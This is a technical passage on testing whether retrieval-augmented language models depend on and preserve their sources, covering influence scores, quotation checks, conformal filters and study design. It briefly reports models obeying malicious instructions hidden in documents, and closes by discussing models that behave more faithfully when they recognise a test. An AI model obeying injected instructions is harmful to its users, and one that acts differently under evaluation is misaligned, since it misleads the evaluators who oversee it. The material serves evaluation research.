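*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tested whether a model's prior knowledge affects influence scores. Trinh and colleagues taught three open models new facts by training them on cybersecurity documents, then compared each model's scores before and after. They used four scoring methods, including ContextCite and a fast version of leave-one-out. The rankings of passages before and after training agreed only moderately, at 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical. The passages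 hadn't changed, so the scores must have depended partly on what the model knew.

Trinh and colleagues also used the scores to guess whether each passage came from the training documents. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The test is harsh because the methods weren't designed for it and the researchers had to add their own rules for turning scores into guesses. A passage can also come from the training documents without the model having learned from it or used that knowledge in its answer.

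Abbas and colleagues had better labels, because they had already used edited passages to identify which answers came from memory. They tested whether influence scores distinguished these answers from the rest. Leave-one-out had an AUC between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models. ContextCite, which they ran on only one model, scored 0.507, or about chance.

These results are compatible with the 0.876 that leave-one-out achieved in Liu and colleagues' test, because that test compared documents with each other, while Abbas and colleagues asked whether an answer came from the documents at all. Abbas and colleagues suggest that removal suits their question poorly because, unlike an edit, it takes away support without making the model choose between two values.

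A small drop in probability, like a correct answer in a no-source run, shows only that the model could probably have answered without the document. In 220 of the cases that Abbas and colleagues examined, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could have produced the original value without any passages, but in 191 of those cases its answer still followed the edited passages.

### A case with perfect citations

Influence scores and citations can conflict for a single answer. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, June 2026) describes a case in which Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, received ten retrieved documents and the question "Were Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood of the same nationality?" The model correctly answered that both film-makers were American and cited exactly the two documents that the benchmark listed as evidence.

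The researchers' software didn't provide probabilities, so they removed each document in turn and had the model write a new answer. They scored the change as

$$\phi = 0.8 \times (\text{change in words}) + 0.2 \times (\text{change in citations}),$$

where each change runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). One of the two cited documents fell below the threshold for influence, while seven of the eight uncited ones reached it. Faizan and Alharthi suggest that passages about other American film-makers may have reinforced the answer.

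The average score was 0.97 out of a possible 1, so removing almost any document changed nearly all the words and citations. If this is the average over the ten documents, even the lowest score must have been at least about 0.65. The cited document had little influence only compared with the others, because the threshold was at least the median score. The model probably reworded its whole answer whenever a document was missing, perhaps while still concluding that both men were American. The case shows that even when citations are perfect, they can't be used to predict how an answer will change when documents are removed, but it is weak evidence that seven uncited documents contributed to the conclusion.

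It also can't show how common such cases are. Faizan and Alharthi checked citations for all 7,405 questions in their dataset but didn't measure influence for all of them, because removing ten documents one by one would have required about eleven runs per question.

A measure based on the visible text can show that a document influenced the answer, but not that it had no influence. Suppose a model always writes the most probable next word, and that word has a probability of 0.9. If removing a document makes the model write a different word, the original word's probability can't be above 0.5, so it has fallen by at least 0.4. But if the probability falls only from 0.9 to 0.6, the word is still the most probable and the text doesn't change. The score is then zero, although the document had a considerable effect. The leave-one-out formula would detect this effect, since $\ln(0.9/0.6)$ is 0.41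 for that word.

### Evidence from inside the model

When a model's weights are available, researchers can also examine how it processes a source. Many studies start with attention heads, components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on as it writes the next one. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) describes "retrieval heads", which copy text from the context into the answer. A head counts as copying a token if it gives the most attention to that token in the relevant passage as the model writes the same token in the answer. The head's score is the share of the answer's tokens that it copies, so a head that copies four out of five scores 0.8. This measure can miss heads that help the model paraphrase or reason about a passage.

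To study citations, *FACTUM* (2026) averages the model's internal representations of the source text, weighting each token by the attention it receives. It then measures how similar this average is to the model's representation of the citation.

Attention measurements are observations, and a model can attend to a passage that has no effect on its answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested total attention as an influence score. It performed nearly as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, so it isn't reliable in general.

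Changing the model's internal state gives stronger evidence. Van Dort and Heuss did this in the experiment on the capital of Uganda. When they copied part of the model's state from the run with the relevant document into the run with the irrelevant one, they scored the effect on the model's preference for starting a citation as

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{irrelevant}}{\text{relevant} - \text{irrelevant}}.$$

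For example, if the preference is 3 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and 0.5 after the change, the score is 0.5, which means the change restored half the difference.

No single component controlled citations. Replacing the output of one attention head in the middle of the model with its output from the irrelevant run removed more than 60% of the citation preference. But inserting a single head's output from the relevant run into the irrelevant run typically restored only 10% to 30% of it. Van Dort and Heuss infer that several conditions must hold before the model cites, and the matching name seems to be one of them.

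The components also affected citations in harder questions with several documents. Strengthening them raised the share of answers that cited exactly the required documents from 0.1% to 2.4%. This is evidence that the components have a general role in citation, though the model still failed nearly every time.

The experiment intervened on the decision to cite, so it doesn't measure how much the document influenced the answer. Van Dort and Heuss propose also tracing how the model produces the answer, then checking whether that process overlaps with the decision to cite. For the drug report, a researcher could copy the internal state at "17-week" from a run with the edited report into a run with the original and see whether the answer changes from 12 to 17. Repeating this at later points in the model could show how the number gets from the report to the answer.

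This kind of work could eventually reveal things that the output doesn't. Abbas and colleagues found that once the passages were in the prompt, the probability of the disputed value didn't help determine whether the answer had come from the passages or from memory. They didn't test attention or other internal signals, which may be more informative. For now, the detailed evidence comes from one small model answering simple questions. Users of commercial services also can't obtain this kind of evidence because they have no access to the weights.

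### Influence is not preservation

A document can strongly influence an answer that distorts it. If a model's training data didn't mention the drug, the report would score high for the general answer, "The drug reduces relapse", and could score just as high for the misreading "over 65". Tracing "65" through the model's components would confirm that the number came from the report, but wouldn't show that the answer had reversed its meaning.

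Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in documents and examined cases where the model obeyed them. In more than 95% of these cases, ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential part of the context. The scores correctly identified what had influenced the answers, but the model had followed an attacker's instructions instead of reporting what was in the documents.

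Influence scores can still help check preservation, because they show which sentences to compare with the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B only the highest-scoring sentences for each of its answers and asked it whether the answer was correct. It judged its answers better this way than with the whole context. A doctor could use the scores to find the sentence about relapse in a long report, but would still have to read it to notice that the trial included only adults under 65.

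## How strong a demonstration can be made

A program can settle some questions about an answer for certain, such as whether the words it quotes are in the source, but it can't settle whether the answer is faithful. To demonstrate fidelity, a tester has to combine several of the experiments described so far, and the result will be a rate with a margin of error.

### Exact quotations

Suppose an answer attributes the quotation "in adults under 65, in one 12-week trial" to the drug report. A program can search the report for exactly those characters, and if it finds them, the quotation is genuine. This check doesn't depend on a judge model or on anyone's opinion.

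Some products build the check in. Claude's citations feature takes the quoted text directly from the document, so Anthropic can say that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". The guarantee covers only the pointers, and in its instructions for extracting data, Anthropic tells developers to check that every field has a citation because the system doesn't guarantee one.

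A genuine quotation may not support the claim it accompanies. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 models answer 222 clinical questions from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, with a word-for-word quotation after each claim. Claude Opus 5 gave a genuine quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but a judge model found that the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. In one case, Claude recommended low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to prevent pre-eclampsia, but the quotation gave only the dose and purpose, not the starting week. GPT-5 mini did best, with quotations that fully supported 78.3% of its claims.

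Most of the missing support was elsewhere in the guidelines. When the judge searched the sections that Claude had read, the share of supported claims rose from 37.1% to 85.1%, so the usual problem was that Claude had quoted too little. In a smaller group of failures, Claude had changed what the quotation said. The judge found 40 claims that stated a recommendation more strongly than the quotation did, and 9 that widened the group of patients.

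Quotations can also mislead by omission. *GRACE* (2026), which presents a set of questions about Canadian law, found that a model often joined separate fragments of a statute and left out the text between them. A simple search would have rejected these quotations as fabrications, but every fragment was in the statute and the researchers considered the results legally valid, so they put them in a separate category between exact matches and failures. Such quotations are still worth checking, because the missing text may contain a condition or exception. For example, a model could shorten a lease's "The tenant may leave early, if the landlord agrees, with 73 days' notice" to "The tenant may leave early, with 73 days' notice", using only genuine fragments.

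*ACL-Verbatim* (2026) describes a system that answers research questions with passages copied from papers. Its instructions specify complete sentences or paragraphs, and one version adds the sentences that introduce the topic. This should make the system less likely to omit a condition stated in a neighbouring sentence.

Even a complete, true paragraph may not apply to the question. *MisleadQA* (2026) gave six models questions they could answer correctly on their own, and added a passage that was true but out of scope. The models chose the wrong answer suggested by the passage on 29% of the questions, though one model did so on 73% and the other five averaged 21%. A quotation from such a passage would pass any character-by-character check.

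A genuine quotation doesn't prove that the model relied on the document either, since the model may have memorised a famous abstract. The tester can rule this out by editing the passage first. A model that recites from memory will then reproduce the old wording and fail the check. This doesn't work when the software inserts the quotation, because the quoted text will match the edited passage whatever the model relied on. The tester then has to check the model's own sentence for the edited value.

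### Retrieval logs

A retrieval log records the documents that a system fetched for each answer. If the log is complete and unaltered, it can prove that the drug report was available to the model. It is even more useful for ruling out a source, because if an answer cites a document that the system never fetched, the model can't have taken the answer from that document during the run.

The log needs to include the text the model received as well as the document's name, because many systems shorten documents. In their study of the two film-makers, Faizan and Alharthi used software that limited each document to 900 characters. A log of titles alone would list a ten-page trial report even if the age limit was on page three and never reached the model.

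Their system also records each request and gives every document a fixed identifier so that other people can replay the search. They discuss a stronger design in which each part of a system cryptographically signs its inputs and outputs, which would let an auditor detect a swapped or altered document. But a signature that proves where a document came from doesn't show how the model used it. They point out that every document and citation could be authentic while passages outside the cited set still shaped the answer.

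Logs are most valuable as a starting point for experiments, because they record the exact input, so a tester can change one word of it and run the request again.

### Removing doubtful claims

When nobody can prove that every claim in an answer is supported, a system can still delete the most doubtful claims until errors become rare. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to do this with a guaranteed limit on the error rate. Their method adapts conformal prediction, a general technique for putting error bounds on a model's predictions:

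1. A model answers $n$ calibration questions for which there is a trusted reference text.
2. A program splits each answer into claims and gives each claim a confidence score.
3. People check the claims against the reference. For each answer, the program finds the lowest cut-off above which every claim is correct.
4. The program sorts the $n$ cut-offs from lowest to highest and picks the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable error rate.
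5. For each new answer, the program deletes the claims that score below that cut-off.

Suppose there are 99 calibration questions and the acceptable error rate is 10%. The program then uses the 90th cut-off. If the new question is of the same kind as the others, the cut-off it would need is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places in the ranking, so there is a 90% chance that the 90th cut-off is high enough. In general,

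$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{every remaining claim is correct}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The upper limit requires that stricter cut-offs only make an answer less specific, and that no two cut-offs are equal. The lower limit holds however bad the model or its confidence scores are, though the program has to delete more when the scores are bad.

Mohri and Hashimoto applied the method to GPT-4. The share of answers without a false claim rose from 30% to 80% for biographies, from 78% to 93% for real search questions, and from 75% to 95% for mathematics problems. The method kept most of the claims.

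If the reference text is the source, the method limits the rate of unsupported claims, but this falls short of fidelity. The guarantee doesn't cover dependence on the source, because a claim from memory counts as correct if it happens to agree with the source. The method also works against preservation. Mohri and Hashimoto describe it as making answers progressively less specific, which is how the full answer about the drug becomes the trimmed one, and even a blank answer counts as correct.

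Deleting claims one by one can also leave the remaining ones without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematics example in which the filter removes an equation but keeps the next step, which begins "Setting these equal". The paper's own filter treats linked steps as a group, and it reached a 90% target on mathematics problems while keeping at least 80% of the claims. A similar filter might protect conditions by linking "the drug reduced relapse" to "in adults under 65", so that it could not keep the finding without the age limit.

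### What the guarantee costs

*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) later tested the method on two models that could search for documents up to three times before answering. With a 95% target, between 95.8% and 97.2% of responses contained no unsupported claim, compared with 56% to 76% without the filter. But between 49% and 90% of the filtered responses were blank.

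In their October study, *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) let the model decide whether to search again and included a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna. On questions from Natural Questions, the same 95% target left only 17% of the responses with any content, and 89% of those were fully supported. The target applies to all responses, including blank ones, so a reader who sees only the non-blank answers can't rely on it.

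Multiplying the two figures shows that the filter cut the share of questions given an answer with an unsupported claim from 35% to about 2%, but also cut the share given a fully supported answer from 65% to about 15%. A hospital might accept that tradeoff, but few people would use a search engine that left five out of six questions unanswered.

Part of the loss probably comes from the small calibration sets. Rehman and Yeh calibrated on 30 questions at a time. For a 95% target, the position in the ranking is then $\lceil 31 \times 0.95 \rceil = 30$, the last one, so the highest-scoring unsupported claim in the calibration set determines the cut-off for every new answer. With 299 questions, the position would be 285, and the 14 worst cases would not affect the cut-off. The models also judged the support for their own claims, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of those judgements.

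The guarantee also assumes that the calibration questions and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning roughly that shuffling them together would make no difference. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) deliberately broke this assumption. When they calibrated the filter on claims from GPT-4 and used it on answers from a small Qwen model, it could miss its target, by a wide margin in mathematics. It also missed the target when they replaced some of the true claims in new answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set restored the target, but the filter then left many more answers blank.

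Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is only an average across questions. If answers meet the standard for 97% of questions about common diseases and 62% of those about rare ones, and a fifth of the questions are about rare diseases, the overall rate is 90%. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that an exact guarantee for each question is impossible without strong assumptions. Methods that adjust the cut-off to the question can reduce the problem. In a test on inventions and landmarks, the method in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) came close to its target within each topic, while the original method did so only on average.

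### A combined study

To demonstrate fidelity, a tester has to change the sources. The study below does this with methods from earlier sections, and all its figures are invented.

A hospital wants to know whether a system reports drug trials faithfully. A tester collects 300 trial reports and writes one question about each, such as "What did the trial find, and in which patients?" The tester also makes a second version of each report, with one detail changed to a different but believable value. The system answers each question five times from the original report, five times from the edited report and five times with no report. A result counts as right if at least four of the five answers give the correct value. For the edited report, the correct value is the edited one.

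| Condition | Right | Share of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | 282 | 94% |
| No report (original value) | 210 | 70% |
| Edited report | 243 | 81% |
| Both the original and the edited report | 231 | 77% |

The 94% is the interpretive evidence. The hospital would get this figure by comparing each answer with its report, and a salesperson would probably quote it. But the answers still match 70% of the time when the system isn't given the report, so having the report makes a match only 1.34 times as likely.

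The 77% is the relevant figure for dependence because it counts only the reports for which the system was right about the original and then changed its answer correctly when the report changed. The system got 282 originals right but failed on the edited versions of 51 of them. Strict accuracy on PFaithBench, the benchmark from Zhang and colleagues, also requires success on both versions, but there the second version lacks the answer.

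If the system gives the edited value in only 3 of the 300 cases when it has no report, the answers that follow the edits are very unlikely to be guesses, because the system is 81 times as likely to give that value when it has the edited report.

A system that could answer from memory may still have used the report, so the difference between 94% and 70% does not show that only 24% of the answers depended on the reports.

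The 77% has a margin of error because the 300 reports are a sample. The 95% interval is

$$0.77 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.77 \times 0.23}{300}},$$

or about 72% to 82%.

The tester should also sort the 57 failures on edited reports by type. Suppose the system gave the old value for 36 reports, mostly declined to answer for 9, and gave other or inconsistent answers for 12. Only the 36, or 12% of all the reports, look like memory overriding the source. The distinction matters because a refusal and a remembered value probably need different fixes.

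To test preservation, graders compare the answers with a list of conditions for each report. In 204 of the 231 successful cases, the answers to both versions keep every condition. To test citations, the tester adds a passage that gives a different value for the same detail. In 183 of those 204 cases, the system cites the passage that contains the value in its answer.

The share of reports that pass therefore falls from 77% to 68% with the preservation measure, and to 61% with the citation measure. The 68%, with an interval of about 63% to 73%, is the closest the study comes to a fidelity rate. However, the tester edited only one detail in each report, so the other conditions might have come from memory. The tester can reduce this problem by choosing at random which listed condition to edit. The 77% then applies to the listed conditions in general, not just to the numbers that were easiest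 to change.

### Setting up a fair test

The tester should write down the conditions and the pass mark before running the system. In their study of citations, Khan and Bhuyan fixed their main outcome and comparisons before scoring anything. They also decided in advance to call post-rationalisation common only if they found an effect of at least eight percentage points, with an interval that excluded zero, on three of the four datasets.

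In the hospital's case, the pass mark might require the lower end of the interval for dependence to be above 70%. The system would pass, since its lower end is 72%, but with a mark of 75% it would fail on the same data. A tester who chose the mark after seeing the result could produce whichever verdict the hospital or the vendor wanted.

Graders should see each answer beside the version of the report that the system received, without being told whether that version is original or edited. Otherwise, a grader who expects the system to struggle with edited reports may look harder for mistakes in those answers. The blind identification test goes further and has the reader work out which version the system received. If a judge model does most of the grading, people should label a sample without seeing its verdicts. In *Verifiable by Construction*, two of the authors each labeled 70 cases this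 way, and Zhang and colleagues found close agreement with the judge.

Running each question several times distinguishes two kinds of system that can look the same in a single run. An 81% success rate on edited reports could come from a system that follows every report about four times in five, or from one that always follows about four fifths of the reports and never follows the rest. Asking again would often correct a failure in the first system but never in the second. The repeats also show how often answers change when the report stays the same, a baseline that serves the same purpose as the no-planting control in tests of citations.

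Repeats don't increase the number of independent cases, however, and neither do extra questions about the same report, as with the ten matches on one famous trial. When $n$ questions come in groups of $m$ and the results within a group have correlation $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent questions. Suppose the tester had used only 60 reports, with five questions on each and a correlation of 0.5. The 300 questions would be worth about 100, and the interval around 77% would widen to between 69% and 85%.

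Khan and Bhuyan faced this problem because one question could produce up to seven cited claims. They resampled whole questions with replacement 2,000 times, recalculated the result each time, and reported the range containing the middle 95% of those results. The hospital could do the same with whole reports.

### How many reports are enough?

Estimating a rate near 77% to within five percentage points takes about 270 independent reports, and narrowing the interval to within two points takes about 1,700.

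A perfect score leaves room for failures as well. Suppose a better system gets all 300 reports right in both versions. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be

$$(1-0.01)^{300} \approx 0.05.$$

So the test can rule out rates much above 1% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 1%. As a rule of thumb, if none of $n$ independent cases fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 reports without a failure. At a rate of 1%, a hospital that generates 2,000 answers a month would get about 20 unfaithful ones.

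Grading errors raise the limit further. If the graders notice only 80% of failures, 300 apparent successes rule out failure rates above about 1.2%. More reports would lower that figure, but they wouldn't show that the graders were missing failures. The tester can check for missed failures by including some answers with deliberate errors and counting how many the graders catch.

### Which claims the results permit

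The table lists the claim that each pattern of results supports. The patterns from the study apply to a single report, except in the last row.

| Result | Permitted claim | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A quotation matches the source exactly | The quoted words are in the source | Whether they support the answer in context |
| A complete log contains the text that the model received | The model had that text | Whether the text affected the answer |
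| A filter calibrated on similar questions has a 95% target | On average, at least 95% of responses contain no unsupported claim, counting blanks | Where the claims came from, and which conditions the filter removed |
| Right with the original, no other runs | The answer agrees with the source on this detail | Whether it depends on the source |
| Right with the original, wrong in repeated runs without a source | The detail probably didn't come from memory | Which of the documents supplied it |
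| Right with the original, old value with the edited version | The answer doesn't depend on the source for this detail | Whether it depends on the source for other details |
| Right with the original, refusal with the edited version | The system failed to report the edited source | Whether memory had anything to do with it |
| Right with both versions | The answer depends on the source for this detail | Whether it keeps the other conditions |
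| Right with both versions, all listed conditions kept | The answer is faithful on the edited detail and preserves the others | Whether the unedited conditions came from the source |
| The same, and the citation follows the value | The citation is also faithful for this detail | Whether other citations in the answer are |
| No failures in 300 independent reports | The failure rate on similar reports is probably below about 1% | Whether it is zero, and how the system handles other documents |

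The hospital could therefore state that, on 300 trial reports, with a particular version of the system and set of instructions, the system followed the tested detail in both versions of the report 77% of the time. This result would not justify calling the system 94% faithful. A doctor who needs to check one important answer can edit the report it was based on and ask again several times, which is quicker and more informative than looking up the average.

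### Other documents and newer models

The 77% is an estimate for reports like the 300 in the study. To see how the rate might change with a different mix of reports, the tester can split them by whether the system could answer from memory. Suppose it passed both versions for 156 of the 210 reports it could answer from memory (74%) and for 75 of the 90 it couldn't (83%). The difference is about nine points, with an interval from −1 to 19, so it could be due to chance. If it is real, a hospital where nine out of ten reports are unfamiliar to the system should expect a rate of about 82%.

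This kind of adjustment works only for types of documents that the study included. If all 300 reports were one-page abstracts, the hospital cannot use reweighting to predict how the system will handle 100-page reports, so it will have to test some.

The result may not apply to a new version of the model, even a more capable one. On PFaithBench, Qwen3.5-27B had a strict accuracy of only 35% in thinking mode, far below the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. A provider can also change how it runs a model without changing the model itself. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested what this does to conformal guarantees. They had eight small models produce lists of possible answers to multiple-choice questions, aiming for 90% of the lists to include the right answer. With the same settings used for calibration, 90% did, but the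 average fell to 64%, and the worst case to 51%, when calibration had used a different temperature (which controls how random a model's choices are) or numerical precision.

In some other cases, the same kind of change did little harm or made the lists too cautious, so there is no standard correction. One remedy they tested is to calibrate separately for every setting the provider might use and adopt the most cautious cut-off, which produces longer lists. The results concern guarantees, not dependence on documents, but they are a good reason to repeat a fidelity test after any change in settings.

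Reusing the same pairs of reports makes the test easier to repeat. Suppose that after an update, 20 reports go from passing to failing and 8 go the other way, so the pass rate drops from 77% to 73%. If the update had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. With a new sample of 300 reports, the tester would need to see a drop of about seven points to be equally confident. The edited reports should stay private. If they end up in the model's training data, a later version may have memorized the edited values, and the tester will no longer be able to tell whether an answer came from the source or from memory.

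### Models that recognise a test

A model might also follow its sources more carefully when it recognises a test. The 77% would then overstate how faithful the system is in ordinary use, and a larger sample would not correct the error. It is unclear how much this affects tests of fidelity, but they contain plenty of clues that they are tests. A model with a search tool may find no web results for an invented drug name, and few real users ask 300 tidy questions in the same format.

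Using two equally strange copies of each document removes one problem, but if both look artificial, the model can recognise both as part of a test, and the comparison between them will still give a good result.

A better approach is to start from real requests. With permission, the hospital could take questions that its doctors asked last month, along with the documents and instructions that the system received, change one detail in the documents and run the requests again in the background. No doctor would see the answers, so nobody could act on an edited dose. If the system followed 81% of the edits in the formal study but clearly fewer in the background runs, the hospital should rely on the lower figure. The gap may arise because the model recognised the formal study as a test, or because real requests are messier or harder. To separate these explanations, the tester could run the same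 real requests with and without obvious signs of a test, such as the heading "Evaluation item 14", and see whether the model follows the documents more often when the heading is there.
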